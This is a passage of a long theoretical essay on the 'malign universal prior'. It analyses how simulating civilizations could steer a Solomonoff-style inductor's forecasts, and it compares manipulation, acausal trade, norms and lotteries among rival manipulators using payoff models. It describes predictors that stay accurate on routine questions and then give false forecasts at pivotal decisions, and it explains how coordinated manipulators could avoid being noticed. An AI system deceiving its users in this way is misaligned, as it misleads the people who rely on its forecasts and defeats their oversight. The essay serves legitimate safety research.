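Asking what the recipient would do if it knew the right weights assumes that there are right weights. Matolcsi thinks there may be an objective fact about how much each world counts. A commenter replied that people partly choose these weights, as they choose their ethical values, though mathematical facts make some choices much more natural than others. If the commenter is right, simulators can still trick an agent by exploiting weights that it would reject after more thought. But two agents might both think carefully and still disagree about whether an offer was fair.

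Simulating the inductor is therefore not enough to make its users a fair offer. A civilization also has to give the users themselves reason to think they may be in a simulation, and then reward them with something they value. That would probably take far more resources than the short simulations in the Oracle story, which contain no people.

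## Choosing between manipulation, trade and non-interference

A civilization that has surveyed distant inductors and the people who use them can compare all five options, which differ mainly in how much they depend on the other side.

| Option | Consent of the other side | Modelling | Cost | Who gains | Decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | None | The civilization models the inductor | Survey and control of output channels | The manipulator | Evidential or updateless; causal only if someone may be running its universe |
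| Acausal trade | Both sides agree | Each models the other's policy | Goods for the partner | Both | Evidential or updateless |
| ECL | No specific agreement | A rough idea of what others value | Help for other values | Correlated agents, on average | Evidential or updateless |
| Simulation-based bargaining | The recipient accepts or refuses | Simulators model the recipient closely | Simulations and rewards | Simulators and rewarded copies | Any for the recipient; evidential or updateless for the simulators |
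| Non-interference | None, unless it is a pact | None, unless it is a pact | Influence given up | The would-be targets | Any if indifferent; as for trade if it is a pact |

A civilization that wants to trade or cooperate must do much of the same survey as a manipulator. After that, manipulation takes only the extra effort of controlling output channels.

### Narrowing the options

A bare inductor has nothing to trade, so a civilization can only manipulate it or leave it alone. An agent with its own goals and policy is harder to manipulate. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, the Oracle recommends surrender because it thinks it is probably in a simulation. With the illustrative approval rates of 90% after a war and 20% after a surrender, it would recommend surrender whenever it put the chance of being in a simulation above 41%. Suppose an agent with the same beliefs chooses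 for itself and considers the real outcome 1,000 times as important as the outcome in a short simulation. It would surrender only if that chance were above 700/701, or about 99.9%. The simulators could lower this threshold by making the simulated outcome matter more, for example by giving the people in the simulation real resources. They would then be offering something in return for the decision, which is simulation-based bargaining.

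The civilization also needs to know what the other side can do in return. A trading partner must be able to deliver or withhold a benefit. The other side may also be able to do harm, either by manipulating an inductor that the civilization relies on or by refusing to trade with it. If the other side can do none of these things, the civilization has no reason to expect anything from it in return for restraint. The only remaining reasons to hold back would be the civilization's own values, correlations with other agents, or better uses for its resources.

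A civilization considering manipulation should compare it with the best alternative use of the same resources, which may be trade rather than spending them at home. Suppose that one act of manipulation is worth 3, and that the same resources are worth 1 at home or 2.5 in a trade. Manipulation is then worth 2 more than spending the resources at home, but only 0.5 more than trading. Good trading opportunities therefore make manipulation less attractive even to a civilization that doesn't care about its targets.

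### A game of mutual manipulation

Correlated decisions matter most when two civilizations can manipulate each other. Suppose each sometimes relies on an inductor the other could steer. Manipulating the other brings a gain g but uses resources worth c, while being manipulated causes a loss l. For example, let g = 3, c = 1 and l = 5. One civilization's payoffs are then as follows.

| | The other manipulates | The other abstains |
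|---|---|---|
| **It manipulates** | −3 | 2 |
| **It abstains** | −5 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 2 more by manipulating than by abstaining, whatever the other side does, but both get −3 if both manipulate and 0 if both abstain.

Let r be how much more likely the civilization is to suffer manipulation if it manipulates than if it abstains:

$$r=P(\text{other manipulates}\mid\text{I manipulate})-P(\text{other manipulates}\mid\text{I abstain})$$

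Manipulating changes its expected payoff by g − c − rl, so abstaining is better if

$$r\,l>g-c$$

This is the condition for cooperation in ECL, where g − c is what a civilization gives up by cooperating and l is the benefit. With these numbers, r has to be above 0.4. If the two civilizations make the same choice with probability m, then r = 2m − 1, so m has to be above 70%.

A causal reasoner ignores r because its choice doesn't affect what the other side does, so it manipulates whenever g is greater than c. It can also be a victim, since, as a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out, others can influence causal reasoners even though causal reasoners don't try to influence others acausally. Two causal civilizations in this game therefore harm each other, and neither has a reason to stop.

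The condition also fails if the manipulator gains more than the target loses. If g were 8, the net gain of 7 would exceed the loss of 5, and no value of r could make abstaining worthwhile. Even exact copies would manipulate each other, since each would end up with 8 − 1 − 5 = 2 instead of 0. If they traded control over the two decisions instead, each would get 8 − 5 = 3, because neither would lose 1 by manipulating. Non-interference makes most sense when manipulation destroys value overall, and trade when each side cares more about the other's decision than its own.

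### When the harm runs one way

The game assumes that both sides have something to lose, but a civilization that never relies on an inductor doesn't. If e is the probability that it relies on an inductor the other side could steer, the condition becomes

$$r>\frac{g-c}{e\,l}$$

The threshold is 0.4 at e = 1 and 0.8 at e = 0.5. If e is below 0.4, the threshold is above 1, so even perfect correlation gives the civilization no selfish reason to abstain.

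A civilization capable of manipulation may well be that safe. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a computable program can't use the true universal prior, so nobody can harm them through it. nostalgebraist also suggests, more generally, that if one candidate in a search understands the search well enough to steer it, the searcher could drop the other candidates and consult that one. This is too strong as stated, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, because steering may take less understanding than carrying out the whole search. Still, it suggests that a civilization able to steer an inductor often has a better way of predicting things than the inductor does.

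A commenter on the same post adds that an induction method that made perfect use of its computing power would be safe, because no manipulator inside it could predict better than its other hypotheses. Real methods aren't that efficient, but an advanced civilization's methods are probably closer to perfect efficiency than a young one's, so civilizations become less vulnerable to manipulation as they get better at manipulating others.

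A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that manipulators and anyone who comes close to using the prior both need an enormous amount of computing power, so the two groups might even live in the same universes. The reviewer thinks the important question is how many civilizations of each kind there are among programs of a given length, and wants at least rough numerical estimates. This overlap would make e larger than it first appears. But having enough computing power to use an inductor doesn't force a civilization to trust one with a pivotal decision, and a civilization that knows how to manipulate inductors has an obvious reason to be careful with its own. I therefore expect e to be small for most capable manipulators.

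Differences in simplicity make the harm even more lopsided. Suppose that on both inductors' machines, a simple civilization's program is 10 bits shorter than the intended model of a complex civilization's data, while the complex civilization's program is 10 bits longer than the intended model of the simple one's data. With no other competitors, the simple civilization can win 99.9% of the posterior and the complex one only 0.1%. Manipulation is then worth about 2 to the simple civilization, and the most it could expect to lose in return is about 0.005. The complex civilization would give up 1 for an expected gain of 0.003, so it leaves the simple one alone whatever the simple one does. The simple civilization therefore has no reason to reward its restraint.

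Simplicity depends on the machine, though, and manipulators look for inductors whose machines favor them. One civilization might be able to manipulate a second, which could manipulate a third, which could manipulate the first. Each could then treat its own restraint as evidence that the civilization threatening it will hold back too. However, the simplest universes probably have short programs on most machines anyone would choose, so their inhabitants may threaten many others while facing little threat themselves.

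Successful manipulators might also use the universes they take over to influence more inductors. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* leaves open whether this would matter much. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a simple civilization gains little weight by capturing a complex universe. The effect would be larger if the captured universe were simple on machines where the captor's own universe is complex.

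### Choosing before knowing one's position

An updateless civilization might still hold back, because it would choose the policy that looks best before it knows whether it is simple or complex. Every successful manipulation has one manipulator and one target. If a civilization considers itself equally likely to be either, each manipulation gives it an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 5. Restraint is then the better policy if r is above 0.4. Here r measures how much evidence the civilization's choice of policy provides about the policies of those that could manipulate it. The threshold is the same as in the two-sided game, even though no civilization has to be both a manipulator and a target.

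If one survey serves a great many targets, the resources spent per target approach zero. The manipulator then gains nearly 3 from each target, and the threshold for r rises to about 0.6.

The assumption of even odds is harder to defend. A civilization could weight its possible positions by simplicity, as the universal prior does. If the manipulator's position were 10 bits simpler than the target's, the civilization would consider itself 1,024 times as likely to be the manipulator as the target, and restraint would look like a terrible policy. But a civilization that also weights the importance of events by simplicity would care 1,024 times less about events in the target's universe than about events at home. Its gain of 3 would shrink to about 0.003, and manipulation would rarely be worthwhile.

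The danger therefore comes from civilizations that expect to be in simple universes but care about complex ones. The civilization in Christiano's story, for example, doesn't find its own simple physics especially meaningful and suspects that the inductor's users live in a more important universe.

Another difficulty is that that civilization discovers how simple its physics is before it begins the survey, so it already knows that it is strong by the time it considers restraint. It must set aside some of its knowledge to choose as though it didn't know this, and it isn't clear how much. If it ignores its physics but remembers its values, it may still be able to infer that it is strong. If it ignores its values as well, it can no longer tell what counts as a gain.

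A young civilization doesn't know how simple its universe is to describe on other civilizations' machines, and it may soon rely on predictions that it can't check, so it has the best reason to commit to restraint. Its commitment protects it only if the older civilizations that threaten it made similar commitments when they were young and kept them, or if they are updateless now. Choosing before knowing one's position can restore restraint among civilizations like these, but it gives no reason for restraint to a strong civilization that starts from what it already knows.

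### Norms instead of deals

Restraint may be easier to sustain as a norm that many civilizations share than as a bargain between two. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that such norms matter more than particular trades. A civilization that makes what most others value may get rewards from many of them at once, instead of one reward from a single partner. Civilizations can also influence what others come to value or tolerate. For example, they might agree not to harm outsiders and refuse certain trades to support the agreement.

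A civilization would find these norms by reasoning about what beings in its position could broadly agree on. Critch thinks moral philosophy has long done something like this. The reasoning appears circular, because whether a norm deserves support depends on whether others who consider it will support it. Critch replies that Payor's lemma can resolve this circularity, as it does for two traders. A widespread practice also helps settle what is expected, since it is an obvious point for strangers to agree on.

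Critch expects many of the norms to concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. One of Critch's examples applies almost directly to the universal prior. If someone opens their mind to you in a way that lets you affect their beliefs, you should give them true and helpful beliefs. Another example is that civilizations in other universes should get our consent before they fill our surroundings with copies of themselves.

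The norm about beliefs would forbid a false forecast at a pivotal decision, but it wouldn't forbid a civilization from using its output channel, so a manipulator that always predicted honestly would comply. The norm about consent is stricter, and it isn't obvious whether someone who uses the universal prior has consented to receiving predictions from every program in it.

Norms could also give an unexposed civilization something to lose. Suppose that membership in a community of traders is worth t, and that manipulating makes a civilization less likely to be accepted as a partner by an amount d. Abstaining is then worthwhile if

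$$r\,e\,l+d\,t>g-c$$

A civilization that never relies on an inductor has e = 0. If t is 4, it should still abstain when d is above 0.5. This argument requires that the other traders can predict whether it manipulates, which may be possible if they already know enough about it to trade with it. It is probably the best selfish argument for restraint among strong civilizations, but it applies only to those that want something they can't easily make or take.

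Critch doesn't claim that norms enforce themselves, since people often treat one another badly despite knowing better. Critch also strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey these norms automatically. The norms may leave civilizations time to work out what they endorse, because nearly everyone would prefer rules they can discover in time.

A reviewer of the post accepts that reasoning is usually more practical than simulation and that thinking about the whole population of traders helps, but doubts that the norms would look much like human morality. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't guess, and have a norm against them. The reviewer also finds the emphasis on boundaries plausible but unsupported by any convincing mathematical model, and doubts that proofs such as Payor's lemma extend far beyond simple games, partly because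 searching for proofs is intractable.

The reviewer's other objection is more damaging for non-interference. Agents that have less to fear from others have less reason to treat them well, and it is unclear whom the norm covers. Humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or might already have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals. The users of an inductor could be outside the norm for the same reasons. Strong civilizations might still include them, but mutual advantage doesn't guarantee it.

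Widespread compliance with the norm may not protect the users either. Suppose that the potential manipulators would together have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model if they all acted. If 99% of them by weight obey the norm, the rest still have 10 times the weight of the intended model, which gives them about 91% of the posterior. A single manipulator with the same total weight would get the same share by acting only 1% of the time.

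This also weakens the case for restraint as self-protection. Suppose a vulnerable civilization expects 90% of the manipulators to act if it manipulates and 10% to act if it abstains. Its choice is strong evidence about theirs, but abstaining lowers their share of its inductor's posterior only from 99.9% to 99.0%. If the chance of harm is proportional to that share, r is about 0.009, not 0.8. With the payoffs in the game, r exceeds 0.4 only if fewer than about 0.15% of the manipulators would still act after the civilization abstained. A norm of restraint can therefore be very common and still fail to prevent manipulation. The problem is much less serious if the manipulators' combined advantage over the intended model is small.

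*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a related comment by Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory. Dai argues that some civilizations won't or can't simulate others, but each one that does can run enough simulations to more than make up for the rest. A reply under the post correctly objects that the number of copies can't simply multiply the weight of the program containing them, so a trillion simulations don't give a civilization a trillion times the prior weight of one. But the calculation above doesn't depend on the number of simulations, and it leads to a conclusion similar to Dai's whenever manipulators start far ahead.

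### If everyone distrusts the prior

Manipulation could also disappear because it has no targets. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests that how humans reason is evidence about how other civilizations reason. If we conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to base decisions on it, they may do the same. Nobody would then use the prior for anything important, so nobody would have a reason to spend resources influencing it.

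This argument applies to civilizations that the other arguments don't cover. A causal reasoner that doesn't care about its targets and has nothing to fear will still leave the prior alone if it expects its manipulation to influence no one. For that to happen, the prior's potential users have to understand the danger and act on it.

According to Xu, the symmetry could break if some civilizations don't realize that the prior is malign or can't coordinate on avoiding it. For instance, a civilization with extraordinary computing power might be able to use a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thought of the idea, before anyone had time to find the flaw.

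If nobody manipulates the prior, it becomes a good guide again, which tempts civilizations to rely on it and others to manipulate it. As an illustration, suppose that, compared with not using the prior, a civilization gains 2 units of value by relying on it for a pivotal decision if the prediction is unmanipulated and loses 5 if it is manipulated. Relying on the prior is then worthwhile if the chance of manipulation is below 2/7, or about 29%. Suppose also that a manipulator gives up 1 unit in advance and gains 3 if its target relies on the prior. Manipulation is then worthwhile if more than a third of potential targets rely on the prior.

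If each civilization treats the others' choices as fixed, universal distrust of the prior isn't stable. When no one relies on the prior, no one manipulates it, so civilizations would benefit from relying on it. Once enough of them do, manipulation becomes worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, a third of the potential targets rely on the prior and 29% of them are manipulated. Civilizations whose choices are correlated can do better, because each knows that if it starts relying on the prior, many others probably will too, and the manipulators will return.

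A few uncorrelated users would be safe in this example because there would be too few of them to attract anyone. But if spreading the survey over many targets reduces the resources needed for manipulation to 0.001, manipulation becomes worthwhile when only 1 in 3,000 potential targets relies on the prior. Xu's argument is therefore convincing for civilizations that think as we do, but if manipulation takes few resources, it holds only if nearly all the others are careful too.

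### Whether anyone would be motivated

Christiano is mainly uncertain about whether any advanced civilization would be motivated to manipulate the prior. He thinks this may depend on the kind of inductor and how much reasoning it has time to do. If the inductor's beliefs would be the same whatever a particular civilization did, that civilization would achieve nothing by manipulating the prior.

He describes three ways the connection could exist. The civilization might commit to its policy early enough for the inductor to reason about it. Its policy might be predictable enough to be correlated with the inductor's beliefs. Or, in a universe that contains reflective oracles, the inductor might be able to simulate the civilization. A crude inductor may meet none of these conditions, in which case its lack of sophistication protects it.

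The missing connection would also be a problem for trade, because a trader's partner has to predict the trader's policy. Indifference to other universes rules out manipulation, trade and ECL. These two doubts make non-interference more likely, but they don't make trade more attractive than manipulation. Only the doubt about whether manipulation is worth the resources could favor trade, since a civilization might care about other universes and find that trade gets it more of what it wants.

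The simpler the manipulators' programs are, the less these doubts should reassure an inductor's users. If the programs are about 20 bits shorter than the intended model, the manipulators can roughly match that model's weight even if only one in a million of them, by weight, acts. In a large population, some civilizations may try manipulation because they reason badly, even if correct reasoning would lead them not to. If the programs are only 3 bits shorter, the manipulators hold 89% of the posterior when all of them act but only 7% when 1% of them do, so ordinary indifference would leave them with little influence.

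The civilizations most likely to go ahead with manipulation are simple, safe from manipulation themselves, and interested in universes they consider at least as important as their own. They also have the most weight in the universal prior to use. Because they have little to fear from the people whose decisions they want to change, they have more reason to bargain with one another than with those people.

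## Agreements among would-be manipulators

Civilizations that can steer the same inductor can also trade over how to steer it. Each can offer to hold back or to steer in an agreed direction, both of which its rivals want. Such an acausal trade reduces the resources each participant needs for manipulation, and it can take place without the inductor's users.

### Whether rivalry makes manipulation pointless

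In 2018 a forum user called X4vier described the problem such a trade would solve. A manipulator's survey takes a lot of computing power but gains the manipulator very little influence, because many other civilizations in about equally simple universes have opposing values. X4vier thought civilizations might prefer to use their computing power for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

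Christiano replied that returns are low only if manipulators already dominate the prior, in which case X4vier has conceded the point. If few civilizations manipulate it, each of them has a lot of influence, so more would join in until it stopped being worthwhile. Christiano argued that by then manipulators would hold a large majority of the weight, and X4vier agreed.

A simple model helps to test this reply. Suppose that manipulating a decision takes resources worth c, that controlling it is worth V, and that each manipulator expects a part of V equal to its share of the posterior. Let the intended model have w times the weight of one manipulator. Civilizations join until the last of N manipulators just breaks even:

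$$\frac{V}{N+w}=c,\qquad\text{so the manipulators' share is}\qquad \frac{N}{N+w}=1-\frac{wc}{V}$$

Suppose V is 1,000 times c. If the intended model has the same weight as one manipulator, 999 civilizations join and together hold 99.9% of the posterior. If it has 900 times that weight, only 100 join and they hold 10%. Christiano's reply therefore works when returns are low because of rivals, but not when they are low because of the intended model. Manipulators get a majority of the posterior only if a manipulator with no rivals could expect to gain at least about twice what it spent.

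In this model the last civilization to join gains nothing, and because the civilizations are all alike, the others gain nothing either. Christiano expected them to do better by agreeing to use their influence to promote compromise values, though he called this a minority view.

### How much rivals could save

Christiano returned to the idea in 2021, in a story he wrote in the discussion of Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* If a civilization concludes that manipulators have a large advantage over the intended model, it will see that its main competitors are other manipulators. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that the manipulators would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources. They would then use just enough resources to dominate the posterior together.

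To illustrate the possible savings, suppose that 100 equal rivals want to control a decision worth 10,000 to whichever of them gets its way. Each rival's weight grows in proportion to its spending, and each values a 1% share of the posterior at 1% of the prize. If one rival spends x and the others spend X in total, its net gain is

$$10{,}000\times\frac{x}{x+X}-x$$

In equilibrium each spends 99 and expects to win 100. Together they spend 9,900, or 99% of the value of the prize.

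Now suppose that they act as one, and that the intended model has as much weight as 1 unit of spending would buy. If the group spends S, its net gain is

$$10{,}000\times\frac{S}{S+1}-S$$

This is highest when S is 99, so the whole group spends what each member would have spent alone.

| | Contest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by each civilization | 99 | 0.99 |
| Total spending | 9,900 | 99 |
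| Manipulators' share of the posterior | 99.99% | 99% |
| Net gain for each civilization | 1 | 98 |

The savings depend most on the assumption that weight grows in proportion to spending. The assumption holds exactly if a civilization spends less by acting with a lower probability, since its weight and expected spending then fall in proportion. It may hold roughly if extra spending goes toward extra copies of a message, because Christiano thinks the chance that a rule will read the data grows about linearly with the number of locations where it is placed.

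But if a few small regions carry most of the available influence, a civilization that already controls them would gain little by spending more. If weight grew with the square root of spending, the 100 rivals would use up 49.5% of the prize instead of 99%. If spending beyond some small minimum made no difference, an agreement would save them almost nothing and could only change what they pushed for.

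### Lotteries, joint pushes and divided decisions

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* proposes a lottery among would-be manipulators. If groups in 100 universes have equal influence over a decision but want different things, each group can exert its influence with a probability of 1%. Each then gets a hundredth of the resources at stake in expectation, which may be worthwhile if those resources are vast. A group can take part without knowing what its rivals want, though it needs to know roughly how many there are.

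But the lottery may not produce exactly one winner. If each universe runs on a deterministic program and makes its own pseudorandom draw, there is a 37% chance that nobody acts on a given decision and a 26% chance that two or more do. If the programs use random bits as they run, each has some histories in which it acts, and the inductor weighs all those histories at once. The lottery then saves resources, but the rivals still work against one another. They could solve both problems by computing a single number from the inductor's data and using it to pick the winner, but they would all need the same numbered list of participants.

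Alternatively, the would-be manipulators could all push for the same compromise values. They would have to know one another's values and weight them in the same way, which is much harder than counting rivals. The effort is worthwhile compared with a lottery if extra resources bring diminishing returns. Suppose a civilization gets √x units of value from x units of resources. A 1% chance of 10,000 units of resources is then worth 1 unit of value to it, while a guaranteed 100 units of resources are worth 10. A lottery over a great many separate decisions would lose most of this disadvantage, because each civilization's luck would average out.

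If value is proportional to resources, a lottery and an equal division are worth the same. A joint push can still be much better if the parties all value something in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* defines a "moral public good" as something that everyone values whether or not they helped to pay for it. In its stylized example, people get a utility of 1 each if they fund simulations of themselves, but 1,000 each if they all fund a shared good called "consensium". Forethought thinks that other kinds of moral trade work less well when everyone's preferences are linear. Manipulators with opposed goals might have no such good to fund, in which case the simpler lottery would do just as well.

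Rivals could also divide the decisions according to who cares most about each. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that civilizations with different values care about different decisions, so very few may be both simple enough to influence a particular decision and interested in it. Suppose civilization A values control of one decision at 10 and of another at 2, while B values the first at 2 and the second at 10. If they flip a coin for each decision, each expects 6. If each takes the decision it cares about more, both get 10, and neither has to adopt any of the other's goals.

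| Arrangement | What participants must know | When it works best | What a defector could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | The number of rivals, plus a shared list if there is to be one winner | Goals are opposed and value is proportional to resources | About half of the manipulators' weight |
| Joint push | One another's values and how to weight them | Returns diminish, or everyone values some common good | About 90% of the posterior in the contest model |
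| Divided decisions | Who cares about which decisions | Interests overlap little | Control of the decisions it cares about least |

### The temptation to leave

An agreement is a trading equilibrium if no party gains by leaving it. In the lottery, a universe that always acts while the other 99 act 1% of the time gets 100/199, or about 50%, of the manipulators' weight. A defector from the joint push gains even more. If the others keep to their 0.99 each, it can spend 896 on its own goals, take 90% of the posterior and gain about 8,100. The joint push saves so much because everyone spends so little, but this also lets one defector easily outspend the rest. Dividing the decisions is less fragile, since A and B in the example could gain at most 2 by cheating.

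*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* predicts that the universes will not defect, for the reasons behind functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. For this to hold, their choices would have to be very strongly connected. Suppose that when one member defects, either all the others do the same and the contest resumes, or none of them do. Staying is worth 98, while defecting is worth 1 in the first case and about 8,100 in the second. A member should therefore stay only if the chance that it would be defecting alone is below about 1.2%. Steeply diminishing returns to spending would make defection less tempting, but would also reduce what the agreement saves.

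This may be a good reason for the parties to bargain early, as Christiano expects them to, before they have worked out what their rivals will do. But bargaining early can also lead to a commitment race.

The parties may also find it hard to reason about one another. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists coordination as an obstacle to manipulation, because civilizations in computable universes can't consult the universal prior to learn about their rivals. In a comment, Wyeth adds that manipulators may share some values, so they might push predictions in the same direction even if they fail to coordinate. A manipulator with no serious rivals wouldn't need to coordinate.

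One commenter on Christiano's 2016 post wanted a model that starts with all the programs in some simple language, instead of programs chosen because they coordinate. Trading networks might be very rare in such a population, with far more programs "trading" with partners that don't exist. The contest model doesn't address this concern because it begins with 100 rivals who know about one another.

### Who gets in, and with what share

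Real rivals would rarely have equal weight. Suppose that two of them compete for a prize V, and that each unit of spending buys A a units of weight and B b units. In the contest, both spend the same amount, and their net gains are

$$\frac{Va^2}{(a+b)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{Vb^2}{(a+b)^2}$$

By agreeing not to compete, they save everything they would have spent, apart from the little it takes to outweigh the intended model. If they divide the savings equally, which is the Nash bargaining solution with the contest as the fallback, A ends up with

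$$\frac{Va^2}{(a+b)^2}+\frac{Vab}{(a+b)^2}=V\,\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each rival's share of the prize therefore equals its share of the weight. If A's program is one bit shorter than B's, A gets two thirds. If it is ten bits shorter, A gets 99.9%, so a bargain over a particular inductor could give nearly everything to the civilization with the shortest program on that inductor's machine. A different civilization might have the shortest program on another machine.

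Other ways of dividing the gains can favor members who contribute little. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two strong players can produce 3 for itself, 2.5 for each strong player, or 2 for each of the three players. The weak player can produce either 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others. If the fallback is no cooperation, the Nash solution gives the strong players 4.33 each and the weak player 5.67. The strong players would do better to leave and cooperate with each other, which would give them 5 each. One compromise that no group would leave gives the strong players 5 each and the weak player 3, which is what it could have produced alone.

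Members would like to keep out newcomers, who reduce everyone's share, but they can't easily exclude one that gets as much weight per unit of spending as they do. In the contest model, such an outsider has about the same reason to compete as a defector has. The members could deter it only by raising their total spending to about 10,000, the whole value of the prize, so it makes more sense to admit it. They can ignore outsiders that get less than 1% as much weight for the same spending, as would civilizations whose programs are more than about 6.6 bits longer than the members' own.

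Admitting more members doesn't make the group much stronger, either. Another commenter on the 2016 post argued that the single shortest program accounts for a large constant fraction of any string's weight, so cooperation among many programs shouldn't matter much. The constant depends on the machine and could be important when the manipulators and the intended model have similar weights. But 100 equal programs together have only 6.6 bits more weight than one alone. If each is 20 bits behind the intended model, all 100 together hold about 0.01% of the posterior. An agreement can greatly reduce the resources manipulators use, but it won't make up for a large deficit in weight.

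The inductor's own civilization might also want to join such an agreement. Its universe may be one of the programs in other inductors' priors, so it could offer to influence those inductors or to refrain from doing so. If it bargained with one rival whose program was ten bits shorter, and they split the gains in proportion to their programs' prior weights, it would get about 0.1%.

The users have a stronger position in decisions about their own future, because the manipulators gain nothing unless someone acts on the inductor's prediction. Suppose that the users can secure 3,000 of the 10,000 by ignoring the inductor and using their own judgment. Manipulators who expected this would do better to leave the users somewhat more than 3,000 than to get nothing, but they would have no reason to leave that much if they expected to fool the users.

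Christiano describes simulations of young civilizations that show which ones commit to manipulation. These simulations might also show which of the manipulators commit to leaving the users a share. The users could then rely on the inductor only if enough of the manipulators made that commitment.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers an extreme case, based on a suggestion by Christiano, in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to build a utility function that will control the entire future. Manipulators would care a lot about this decision, so the utility function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. If the manipulators had merged their values through acausal trade, it might also include some fraction of human values. If they merged values in proportion to weight, that fraction would depend mainly on whether any civilizations with humanlike values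 live in universes with short programs, because the humans making the decision would have little weight of their own.

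## What an inductor would be told under each arrangement

An inductor's users see only its forecast, which is the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. The manipulators' arrangements can move that average from nearly 1 to nearly 0 without any change in the users' own world.

### One forecast, several arrangements

Suppose the users ask whether a plan will succeed. The intended model gives it a probability of 0.9, and after all the data so far the manipulators together have 1,000 times the intended model's weight. If the manipulators' own forecasts average m, and all other programs have negligible weight, the inductor's forecast is

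$$P(\text{success})=\frac{0.9+1000\,m}{1001}$$

The table is an illustration, as are the later calculations that start from these numbers.

| Arrangement | Manipulators' average, m | Sum | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference, with honest forecasts | 0.9 | 900.9/1,001 | 0.9 |
| Evenly split rivals | 0.5 | 500.9/1,001 | 0.500 |
| One universe has 99% of the manipulators' weight and favors the plan; the rest oppose it | 0.99 | 990.9/1,001 | 0.990 |
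| The same universe opposes the plan; the rest favor it | 0.01 | 10.9/1,001 | 0.011 |
| Agreement to encourage the plan | 1 | 1,000.9/1,001 | 0.9999 |
| Agreement to discourage the plan | 0 | 0.9/1,001 | 0.0009 |

The forecast is also 0.9 under non-interference if the civilizations never use their output channels, because they then have no weight by this point and the intended model alone determines the forecast. A trade in which the users give something in return for honest forecasts also gives 0.9. A fair offer made through simulations needn't change the forecast either, since it adds a reward to one of the users' options.

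Evenly matched rivals cancel one another out, which leaves a forecast near 0.5 instead of restoring the intended model's forecast. To users, this looks like ordinary uncertainty. The intended model still has a slight effect. If it gives a second plan only a 0.3 chance, the inductor's forecasts for the two plans are 0.5004 and 0.4998, so users who choose the higher number still choose the better plan. That works only if the balance is almost perfect. If 501 parts in 1,000 of the manipulators' weight favor the second plan and 499 oppose it, its forecast rises to 0.5008 and users would choose the worse plan.

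A civilization whose universe has 99% of the manipulators' weight can ignore its rivals. That share requires a lead of only about 6.6 bits over all of them combined, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that one simple universe may well dominate any given version of the prior. The users then get that civilization's answer, whether or not anyone has made an agreement.

### Whether a lottery looks different from a compromise

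If 100 rivals share the manipulators' weight equally and half of them want the plan to go ahead, the inductor's prediction under a lottery depends on what the losers do.

| Form of lottery | Forecast if a supporter wins | Forecast if an opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, and the losers repeat its answer | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| One winner, and the losers stop printing | 0.991 | 0.082 |
| One winner, and the losers forecast honestly | 0.901 | 0.891 |
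| Each rival acts in a random 1% of its histories | 0.536 | 0.536 |

In the third row, the winner gets almost nothing because the 99 losers outvote it by reporting the truth. A lottery therefore needs a rule that losers stay silent or support the winner. In the last row, there is no single winner, and supporters and opponents work against each other with a hundredth of their full weight.

A joint compromise produces a forecast of 0.9999 or 0.0009, as does a lottery whose losers repeat the winner's answer, so nobody could tell the two apart from one forecast. Over many pivotal decisions, the lottery would serve different sets of goals at different times, while the compromise would keep serving the same mixture. But users may face only a few such decisions and may never learn which forecasts were false.

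The compromise can also lead to fewer false forecasts than the lottery. If the supporters would gain exactly what the opponents would lose, the plan is neither good nor bad under the compromise values. The members then have no reason to risk their weight, and the users get an honest forecast of 0.9. Under the lottery, the winner would still push the forecast one way or the other.

### Accurate until it matters

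Manipulators forecast routine events accurately under all these arrangements to keep their weight in the inductor's predictions. Xu speculates that for unimportant questions, the best programs could contain civilizations that value accurate prediction for its own sake and concentrate on the versions of the prior that favor them. Xu isn't sure whether this would be harmful, but worries that such civilizations might want to make our universe more predictable.

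An agreement can change the timing of false forecasts. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests treating all the possible simulations of the inductor's world as a single hypothesis, with fixed physics and an unknown moment of intervention. Rivals who care about different decisions will intervene at different moments. Let h be the share of the manipulators' weight that says the plan will certainly fail, while the rest forecast honestly. The inductor's forecast is then

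$$\frac{0.9\,[1+1000(1-h)]}{1001}$$

This is 0.81 if h is 10%, 0.45 if h is 50% and 0.0009 if h is 100%. A tenth of the manipulators can barely move the forecast alone, so in a trading equilibrium all the manipulators would save their false forecasts for the same few pivotal decisions. Rivals might do this without a bargain if one decision obviously mattered most to all of them, but they would still have to push the forecast in the same direction.

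Agreement also keeps rivals from losing weight to each other. Suppose two rivals each have 500 times the intended model's weight. One gives a plan no chance of success, the other gives its honest estimate of 0.9, and the plan succeeds. The first rival drops out, and the honest one now has nearly all the weight. An accurate rival can therefore displace one that makes a false forecast, even when the intended model has too little weight to do so. If both rivals make the same false forecast, only the intended model contradicts them.

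The two cases would also look different to users who could inspect the programs separately. If the rivals were split, users would see programs that had given identical answers for years suddenly give opposite answers to one important question. If the rivals had an agreement, users would see 99.9% of the weight on one answer and a single program, with 0.1%, giving a different one. They could easily mistake that program for an ordinary bad hypothesis.

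### What enough data guarantees

The universal prior comes with a mathematical guarantee that seems to rule out lasting manipulation. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives it in a simple form for a world whose data a program in the mixture predicts with certainty. If w is that program's prior weight, and P is the inductor's forecast for what actually happens at each step, then

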